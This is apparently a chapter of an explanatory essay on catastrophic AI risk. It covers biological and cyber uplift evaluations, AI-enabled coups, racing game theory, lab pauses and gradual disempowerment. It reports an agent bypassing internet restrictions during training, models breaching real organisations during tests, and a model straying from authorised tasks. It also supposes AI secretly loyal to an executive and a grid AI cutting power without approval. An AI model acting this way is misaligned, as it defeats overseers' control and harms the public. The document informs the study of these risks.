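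Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. AI seemed to help more with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, though chance could explain that difference (P = 0.059). Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

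So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks, and Hong and colleagues suspect that novices couldn't recognise bad answers. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes and teach better, so the trial is weak evidence of how much it would help. But the trial does show that high scores on written tests can overstate practical usefulness, because models of that period already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks.

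More recent evidence is less reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its June safety report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, measures the models against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to make new weapons of this kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold. It judges that the model falls short of the higher one, but says this is much less clear than for earlier models. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant *uplift*, an increase in what they can do compared with the tools they already have. Anthropic reached the same judgements about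 both thresholds for the later Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty.

The strongest evidence about the higher threshold came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the teams included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the three teams without one produced better plans than any team with one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. However, there were only six teams, and all of them used AI, so the time saved was estimated rather than measured.

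Anthropic also ran a chemistry trial in which seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. The model helped people working outside their specialty, and more expert users benefited more. But it couldn't solve the practical problems of carrying out their plans at scale, and it sometimes made up figures and presented them as confidently as the real ones.

These exercises produced plans that nobody tried to carry out, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The company has a commercial reason to play down the danger, and perhaps a reason to exaggerate it, since a dangerous model sounds impressive. Still, the results are consistent with those of Hong and colleagues. Current AI seems to help capable people more than novices. The argument about mass destruction becomes much stronger if AI can also make novices capable. A superintelligence would know more than the best specialists,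 so a lack of expertise would no longer hold back anyone it was willing to help.

### Material barriers and better defences

But besides acquiring knowledge, an attacker has to obtain materials and equipment, get everything to work and avoid arrest. Bostrom's nuclear example supports this objection, because a clearer explanation of the physics wouldn't give a terrorist any enriched uranium. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory, so a novice working alone would have faced further difficulties.

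Material barriers make success less likely, but AI could still increase the risk greatly by removing the need for expertise. Suppose one in a hundred would-be attackers has the necessary knowledge, and one in fifty of those can overcome the practical obstacles, so one in 5,000 succeeds. If AI gave all of them the knowledge and the practical obstacles stayed the same, one in fifty would succeed, a hundred times as many. The real increase would probably be smaller, because people who have the knowledge today also tend to be better at the practical work. Material barriers are a much stronger safeguard against nuclear weapons than against biological ones, because a disease can spread by itself from a small release. AI could also weaken some of these barriers. For example, Anthropic's chemistry testers found that Mythos 5 was good at planning how to acquire what an attacker would need.

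Hacking involves few material barriers, and an AI can carry out the attack itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in April 2026, described the Anthropic model as a step up from its predecessors. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In three of ten attempts, it also took over an entire simulated company network, a 32-step task that no AI had completed before. By May, a newer version had succeeded on the first network in six of ten attempts and on a second, which no model had taken over before, in three of ten, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

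The institute has also raised its estimate of how fast AI's hacking abilities are growing, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold in a year. By February its estimate was every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though this may have been a one-time jump.

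These tests were easier than a real attack on a well-protected target because the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. The institute also told the model to attack and gave it network access, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model can't reliably attack hardened networks on its own. The results show that AI can do work against weak targets that would take human professionals days, but not whether it could break into a well-defended power grid. They give only a rough idea of what a superintelligence could do.

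Defenders can use AI too. A software company can run a capable model on its own programs and fix the flaws before criminals find them. Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5 to vetted organisations that protect critical software, which gave them a head start.

Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers will often keep the advantage anyway. Developers update web browsers frequently, but the software in power and water systems can go unrepaired for years or decades, because the systems have to keep running or the supplier no longer exists. In biology, developing a cure usually takes longer than releasing a disease. They also cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American programme to intercept nuclear missiles, which never produced a reliable shield.

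They are convincing about old infrastructure, since an operator who can't install a repair gains little from finding a flaw. Their more general claim, that an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw while defenders must fix them all, is weaker, because an intruder who finds a flaw in a monitored network still has to avoid detection. AI might also speed up the development of vaccines and other protections. Bostrom accepts that a period of vulnerability can end once protection becomes affordable, but a great many people could die before then. Defenders would therefore benefit from getting the most capable systems well before attackers do.

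### Keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes to secure that lead by treating AI somewhat like nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Threats of retaliation can deter governments, which have much to lose, but do little to deter a terrorist who expects to die. States therefore have to limit what terrorists can do. Even rival states share an interest in this. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on dangerous weapons during the Cold War for similar reasons.

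The proposal begins with the specialised chips that developers use to train advanced AI. Few companies can make them, and governments can license, count and inspect them, much as they do enriched uranium. The chips could also report their approximate location and stop working if somebody smuggled them abroad.

Developers would also have to protect a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Hendrycks and colleagues think it's unrealistic to keep the weights from a superpower's spies, so they aim to keep them from terrorists and disloyal employees. They worry even more about publication, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. They suggest an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Companies that offer such models to the public would train them to refuse dangerous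 requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check who their customers are.

The comparison with uranium has limits. Every nuclear bomb needs its own fissile material, but a stolen model can run on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computing power. Controls on chips are therefore more likely to delay the spread of a dangerous ability than to prevent it permanently, though defenders could use the delay. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 supports the doubts about keeping weights from spies. The company thinks a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without the safeguards.

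If these controls worked, they would leave the most powerful AI in the hands of a few governments and companies. This would make destruction by a small group less likely, but it could make domination easier.

### How obedient AI could make a coup easier

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight, police to make arrests and officials to collect taxes, and any of them might refuse, leak plans or change sides. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. The possibility of refusal also restrains rulers who never face a mutiny, because they have to avoid giving orders that too many people would reject.

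*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this restraint and let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. In one scenario, a country's leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The minister who wanted to cut power to opposition districts, for example, would no longer have to worry that an engineer would refuse or call a journalist.

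A coup could also begin inside an AI company. Its chief executive could have the company's systems trained to be secretly loyal to her, and the army might buy them after they passed every security test. Once the systems controlled enough weapons, they would carry out her coup. This resembles the deception that MIRI fears from a misaligned system, except that a person would have arranged it. Alternatively, a few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its superhuman abilities in strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design to gain power until they could take over.

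A dictatorship of this kind could be very hard to end. Dictators have lost power through mutinies, popular revolts, foreign defeats and their own deaths. AI soldiers that stayed obedient wouldn't mutiny, and they would crush a revolt if ordered to. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime". If the regime also had a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, no foreign power could defeat it. The dictator would still die eventually, but the AI might enforce his choice of successor. Almost everybody would then have lost any say in humanity's future, even though a few people were still in charge.

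There is no such coup to study, but researchers have measured persuasion, one of the relevant abilities. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that included 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They increased agreement by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something unrelated, and AI increased it by 4.6 points more than they did.

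In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI increased donations more than three times as much as talking to a professional fundraiser.

AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from the amount of information it provided. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims.

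The effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on new donations.

Changing somebody's view of a policy by a few points is much easier than persuading a general to commit treason, so these experiments don't show that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. But a group that wanted power might not need that much persuasion. AI can talk to millions of people at once and return to them every week, which might make up for the way its effects on their views fade. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that a company could gain influence by deciding which positions its AI will argue for, even if everybody had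 equal access to it.

To prevent domination, Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on great powers stopping one another. They expect that if one power tries to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals will sabotage the attempt with cyberattacks or, in extreme cases, physical attacks on data centres. They hope the threat of sabotage will deter such attempts. They call this form of deterrence *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It might restrain a race between states, but it would give people little protection against their own government.

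Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest safeguards within countries and companies. Developers would enforce rules against using AI to seize power, check their systems for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable ones with several independent groups. Governments would buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures could prevent any one group from gaining a monopoly without making dangerous AI available to everyone. But AI that refuses to help with a coup is less obedient, which could create other dangers.

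A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* adds that the people behind such a coup would probably make it much easier for misaligned AI to take power, because they would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use other people to control it.

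## The case that careless use would be enough

The arguments about takeover and misuse both assume that a machine or a person has a dangerous goal. Most industrial disasters have happened without one. Managers wanted a launch to go ahead or a chemical plant to make money, and they took risks they hadn't noticed or had chosen to accept. If people took similar risks with a superintelligence, the result could be far worse than an explosion at one plant, even if the system had no interest in power and its users meant well.

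*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into four groups by cause. Intentional risks come from people using AI to do harm, internal risks from AI that is hard to control, accidental risks from mistakes in complex organisations, and environmental risks from competition that pushes everyone into taking risks. Incautious use covers the accidental and environmental groups. A company can reduce accidents by improving its own procedures, but it can't remove the pressure from its rivals by itself.

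People could also cause a catastrophe by giving a very capable system a badly worded instruction, or by handing over so many decisions that they could no longer check them.

### Getting exactly what was asked for

In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a young man enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't make it stop. Rendall and colleagues compare him to designers who give an AI the wrong objective.

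Suppose the director of the power grid tells her system to make sure that no transmission line overloads this winter. She also wants homes to stay heated, but she doesn't say so, because any human engineer would know that. The surest way to prevent overloads is to send less electricity. The system has the authority to cut supply without asking, so it disconnects a whole region in January, and people freeze before anyone restores the power.

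For this to happen, the director had to leave out something she took for granted, the system had to find a solution she hadn't imagined and be able to act without approval, and the harm had to come faster than she could correct it. A more capable system is more likely to find a solution its user hadn't imagined, because it searches much more widely. A weak system finds only the ordinary solutions, which people have usually thought about.

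An obvious objection is that a superintelligence would know what she meant. Rendall and colleagues reply that it might know and still follow the objective it had. But a system that understands its user's wishes and disregards them is misaligned, so their reply describes the first route. The case is one of careless use only if the user hasn't thought the instruction through. The director might really have believed that overloads must stop whatever the consequences. A system that asked before doing anything drastic would catch most such mistakes, unless she had switched the questions off because they slowed the work. Taken alone, this seems the weakest of the four mechanisms.

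Carelessness has already caused a small accident of this kind during training. Researchers at OpenAI were training a system to write helpful, uplifting text when they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while tidying up the code. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the system then learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped it overnight. The system had learned to do what the reversed reward favored. Many larger accidents also begin with a slip by competent people.

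### Accidents in complex organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are normal in complex systems, because nobody can foresee all the ways the parts will affect one another. A small fault interacts with something apparently unrelated, the operators misread the situation, and their response comes too late or makes things worse. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a maintenance tag hung over the position lights for certain valves, so the operators didn't notice that an important valve was closed, and part of the reactor core melted.

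Hendrycks and colleagues stress that such accidents don't require competition. By 1986 the space race had largely faded, yet NASA launched the shuttle Challenger despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws, because it had come to put the pace of launches ahead of safety. The shuttle exploded about 73 seconds after liftoff, killing everyone on board. In 1979 a procedural mistake and poor maintenance released anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. The laboratory is an imperfect example because it belonged to one side in the Cold War, but no deadline forced its staff to neglect the equipment.

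Safeguards can also be in place without providing real protection. Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, disclosed that the US Air Force kept the unlock codes for its intercontinental missiles set to eight zeros until 1977.

AI makes this kind of carelessness easier in one respect, because even its developers don't fully understand how it works. They have no theory comparable to the well-tested physics that reactor engineers rely on, and serious flaws can stay hidden behind excellent results. The Go program KataGo played far better than humans, but researchers found a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently. An organisation that judged a system by its successes could easily miss a flaw like that.

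However, complex and hazardous operations can avoid catastrophe, as some organisations that run aircraft carriers and air traffic control have done. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this partly to a safety culture, in which staff treat safety as a goal of their work and can report problems without fear of punishment. They also advise organisations to focus on keeping small accidents from growing, since preventing every accident is unrealistic.

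In 2026, misconfigured tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google led AI models to enter the computer systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

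The carelessness was in how people set up the tests. A test of hacking ability is safe only if the model can't reach anyone else's computers. The testers hadn't made sure of that, though it is a basic precaution and Anthropic advertises its caution. A model that attacks a computer during a hacking test is doing roughly what its testers want, so this kind of mistake can cause harm even if the model has no hidden goal. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, which raises harder questions about what the agents were trying to do.

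None of these accidents came close to ending civilisation. Distance, time and human intervention usually limit the damage, but AI could weaken all three. Anyone who obtained a leaked model could copy it, and any hidden flaw in a model would be present everywhere it was used. Automated systems can also react to one another faster than people can follow. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs amplified an ordinary market movement until a trillion dollars of share value disappeared within minutes.

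The market soon recovered, but recovering from a war might be impossible. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine several countries giving AI the power to retaliate against attacks. One system wrongly detects an attack and strikes back, its target's system responds, and the exchange is over before anyone has found the original error. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a malfunction and didn't pass it on. An automated system might have treated the alarm as real.

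This accident could become a catastrophe only if governments had already removed the people who could stop it. Governments would need a reason to think that keeping those people involved was even more dangerous than removing them, and competition could provide one.

### Why rivals skip precautions

Testing takes time and money. A developer that does less of it can release its product earlier, which puts pressure on the others to do less too. Even managers who want to be careful may decide that caution would only let a less careful company take the market.

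Companies in ordinary industries already neglect safety under competitive pressure. Under pressure from foreign carmakers, Ford designed and built the Pinto in 25 months, with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear-end collision. Boeing's rivalry with Airbus contributed to the inadequate testing and pilot training behind the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. When Microsoft launched its AI search engine in 2023, its chief executive announced that a race had begun. An executive at the company had written in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things they could fix later. Within weeks of the launch, the search engine's chatbot was sending threatening messages to users.

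Rendall and colleagues regard a race between states as especially dangerous because no authority can punish the United States or China as courts and regulators can punish a carmaker. They expect such a race to leave less time for alignment work, draw money and people away from it, and make the two countries reluctant to share what they learn. Secrecy would also limit public debate. When many groups can act independently, the least cautious one may determine the outcome. A 2020 survey that they cite counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

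Two countries can end up racing even if both would prefer to be careful. Suppose each gives 100 points to winning the race safely, none to losing it, and minus 100 to a loss of control, which harms both equally. Caution removes the risk of losing control but slows development. If both countries are cautious, or both race, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins. The table shows the average payoffs for two beliefs about how likely a race is to end in loss of control.

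| What the two countries do | Payoffs if the believed risk is 10% | Payoffs if the believed risk is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 50 each | 50 each |
| One races and the other is cautious | Racer 80, cautious country −10 | Racer 20, cautious country −40 |
| Both race | 35 each | −10 each |

With a risk of 10%, for example, a country that races alone gets

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) = 80

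while two racing countries get

0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (−100) = 35

each. If the other country is cautious, racing is worth 80 and caution only 50. If the other country races, racing is worth 35 and caution −10. So each country races whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 35 when they could have had 50. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of sensible individual choices that leave everyone worse off.

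With a risk of 40%, a country that expects its rival to be cautious does better by being cautious too, because mutual caution is worth 50 and racing alone is worth only 20. A country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, so the result now depends on whether the countries trust each other to be cautious. Under these assumptions, the change comes at a risk of 25%, where racing alone and mutual caution are worth the same.

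How bad loss of control would be matters as much as how likely it is. If L is the number of points that each country would lose, mutual caution can last when the believed risk is above

50 / (100 + L)

If L is 100, the threshold is 25%. If a government thought human extinction nine times as bad as that, L would be 900 and a risk of just over 5% would be enough. Governments act on what they believe, so two governments that put the risk at 10% would race even if it were really 40%. Each would expect to gain 35 points, but at the real risk each would lose 10 on average.

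*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the case for racing to build ASI itself implies that the danger is high. That case assumes that the first country to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage. But a system that could defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous if people lost control of it. For one country to get that far ahead before rivals could copy or sabotage its work, AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. Whoever commanded the system might also use it to end democracy in the winning country.

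They conclude that the superpowers face a problem of trust, like the one in the right-hand column of the table. Each would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would. If the risk were 40%, each would need to believe that the other was more likely than not to be cautious. If the risk were 60%, about 22% confidence would be enough. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections needn't be perfect. An ASI project would need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Rendall and colleagues point out that better algorithms could eventually undermine inspections by letting people develop ASI on widely available hardware.

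A government can still fear its rival more than it fears losing control of its own ASI. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as extinction, it will go ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about generals who would accept a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid a 99% chance of losing a war. In both examples, the decision-makers might be reasoning correctly from their own preferences, but the rest of humanity would have good reason to object.

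A more detailed model comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* They fix the chance that a racing winner loses control at 15% and vary C, the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Pausing is the better reply to a rival's pause when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × P − 1

Here W is how much the winner gains over the loser, from 0 to 1, and s is the racer's safety level, 0.85. P is the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. B measures how much of an advantage racing gives, and equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build ASI. For two equal countries in a winner-takes-all race, with σ at 0.1, the threshold is

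(1 / 0.15) × (1 − e⁻¹·⁵) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.6

The countries race if the cost is below 1.6, and above that they can both pause if they trust each other. Once the cost passes about 8.9, each does better to pause even if the other races, because a cautious country in this model still has some chance of winning safely. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the first threshold would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8. The belief that the winner takes everything therefore makes the race much more dangerous.

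The model also allows for an awkward case in which the leading country pauses and the one behind races to catch up. The model has only two players, who each choose once, and the 15% is estimated from surveys of researchers. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, though the algebra doesn't depend on that. Roussel and colleagues make a good case that a pause can serve a country's own interests. They offer less evidence that governments now believe the danger is great enough. Opinion polls and safety summits show concern, but governments can attend summits without giving anything up.

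The United States and China may not be racing to reach superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to get there first. They add that Washington has allowed sales of advanced chips to China, which would be strange in an all-out race. They worry that talk of a race could start one by persuading each side that the other will never hold back.

### Developers that held back

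Companies under heavy competitive pressure did stop some of their work in 2026. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

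In September an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. The company stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters. Meta says it delayed its Muse model for months over safety.

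These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. A company that believed any delay would be fatal would not have stopped training its best models. The pauses also fit the payoff table, since the incidents gave managers a reason to raise their estimates of the risk. But the companies at OpenAI's and Anthropic's level mostly paused after something had gone wrong, and they decided for themselves when to resume. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after restarting its largest run. A few weeks' delay does a company much less harm than letting a rival reach superintelligence first, so the pauses are weak evidence about what a company or government would do if pausing risked that outcome.

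### Handing over decisions that people can no longer check

A catastrophe could also result from a series of steps that may each be sensible at the time, without an accident or a reckless rush. The grid director gave AI full control in one step, but an organisation could do so gradually. It might start by checking an AI's advice, then check less often as the advice proves reliable, and stop when competitors that don't check act faster. Once its experts have gone, it can neither judge the system's decisions nor manage without it.

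*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. People influence these institutions visibly by voting and choosing what to buy, and less visibly by being needed. If AI replaced human labour and thought, people's influence would shrink, and institutions could drift away from what people want even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

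Workers earn wages and spend them, so businesses have a reason to make what people want. Wages have been around 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others. An AI that could do nearly all cognitive work would leave much less other work for people. Firms would have strong reasons to use it, because they could copy a trained system at will, and it could work without sleep and wouldn't have to be paid a minimum wage. People would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to make worthless, which would speed up the change.

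The early stages might look like success. In one simplified model, wages rise as AI makes workers more productive, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Even after that, people might stay rich through investments or payments from the state, but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, even as the overall economy booms.

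States depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and administrators, and obey the law. Governments that needed educated workers and willing recruits had reason to build schools and extend political rights. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI companies, and used AI to run its offices and its army, would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. Officials trying to save money could gradually remove the same dependence on people that a coup with obedient machines would remove.

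A similar argument applies to culture. Ideas survive only if people pass them on, which limits how much harm an idea can do. A belief that destroyed everyone who held it would die out with them. If AI systems wrote, chose and spread most of what people read, and increasingly communicated with one another, harmful ideas would depend less on human survival. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would lose the ability to change direction if a future full of AI companions and AI-written stories turned out badly, though they don't think such a future is obviously bad in itself.

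Changes in one area could also weaken the defences in another. Suppose voters try to protect jobs by taxing automation. The companies that profit from AI can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising against the tax. If they succeed, they grow richer and can spend more next time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintended outcome of many interacting agents. Since no single system causes it, making each system safe would not be enough, and much of the remedy would depend on how societies introduce AI and provide for people who lose their income.

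### Whether voters and owners could stay in charge

A natural objection is that machines don't need to share people's goals, as long as people own them and governments answer to voters. Shareholders receive a factory's profits without working there. In most rich countries, pensioners do little paid work, but governments take great care not to upset them because they vote. If AI made society much richer, citizens could vote themselves a share of the wealth and decide what the machines produce.

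Kulveit and colleagues reply that ownership and votes would become harder to use. An owner who insisted on understanding every major decision would lose business to owners who let AI decide, and AI would do too much, too quickly, for anyone to supervise closely. The remaining owners would hold legal title to companies they couldn't really direct. Voters would rely on AI for political information, and the state and the companies would have better tools than ever for influencing them. Coordinating to stop the process would become harder as the need for it grew.

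This reply shows how each safeguard could weaken, but not that all of them would fail. There has never been a democracy that could do without the work of almost all its citizens, so history offers only partial comparisons. Pensioners have kept their influence without being economically necessary, but they live among workers who expect to grow old and who would resent seeing their parents abandoned. Norway has remained democratic while its government receives large oil revenues, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens to work.

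Timing may therefore matter a great deal. People who still had economic power could use it to secure lasting rights, such as shares in AI companies or constitutional limits on what officials may delegate. If they waited until their work was worth little, they would have only their votes to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

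Another criticism is that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, assume uninterrupted progress in AI, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. If progress stalled while people were still better than machines at many important jobs, institutions would still need people. A crisis along the way might also make governments reverse course. Even so, gradual disempowerment doesn't require a sudden leap in AI ability or a single winner, so it could happen in a slower and more ordinary future than the race argument assumes.

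Some of the people building these systems now warn about such an outcome. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote that superintelligence was "arriving" and that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He expects AI to speed up nearly every field beyond what people can understand or monitor, and finds it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

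Wang's main evidence was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, which an Anthropic mathematician had announced two days earlier after working with Claude. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports his argument that AI should soon be able to automate AI research, since that work is much less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, partly by computer, and this one had already passed several such checks. Few decisions in business or government can be checked that way, so the inference is shakier than it sounds, and success in mathematics is weaker evidence of how well AI would make those decisions. If people delegated them anyway, they would have no comparable way to find the errors.

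Wang rejected the view that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe, calling it lazy thinking in the industry. He noted that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called for AI companies to spend most of their computing power on serving customers and much less on AI that improves itself. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to his warning by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

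Wang thinks a good outcome will probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he doesn't say whether Meta is on that path.

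## The case that these fears are overstated or misdirect policy

Wang fears that AI able to prove famous theorems could soon be running much of society. Many sceptics accept that AI could prove such theorems but doubt that it would soon run much of society. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for this doubt in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed most of life over several decades while people stayed in charge. A "normal" technology can still do harm. As the journalist Derek Thompson summarises their view, new technologies normally bring monopolies, financial bubbles and lost jobs.

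Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the effects of AI will come slowly even if its abilities grow fast. They don't predict that AI will stop improving. When many people were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5, the two wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that this was no reason to agree with them, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to disagree.

### Capability and power

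Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "superintelligence" conflates capability (what a system can do) with power (the ability to change one's surroundings). People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think AI should be compared with a group of people who also have AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than that group.

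MIRI expects a capable enough system to gain power whatever people do, which would make safety depend on the system's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing, but they think people can decide how much power AI systems get. With a power grid, for example, they would worry less about how capable the system is than about whether it can reach the grid's control links.

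Narayanan and Kapoor allow that AI sometimes leaves people with nothing to add, as in chess, where a player with a program can hardly do better than play the program's moves. But they think few important tasks are like chess. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, objected that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they meant trained teams with good data and software, whose abilities don't depend much on biology.

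The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues provide some evidence against the second prediction. They don't refute it, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about an earlier test. But Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and the AI's lead over the debaters seems to have depended on speed. A debater using an AI could presumably have kept up, though mainly by passing on what the AI wrote.

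Their comparison also depends on the AI on the human side being trustworthy. If the ministry's AI advisers had the same hidden flaw as the system running the grid, they would not make the ministry any stronger.

### Why the effects might take decades

Before a new AI method can have large effects, it has to become a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to reorganise around it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

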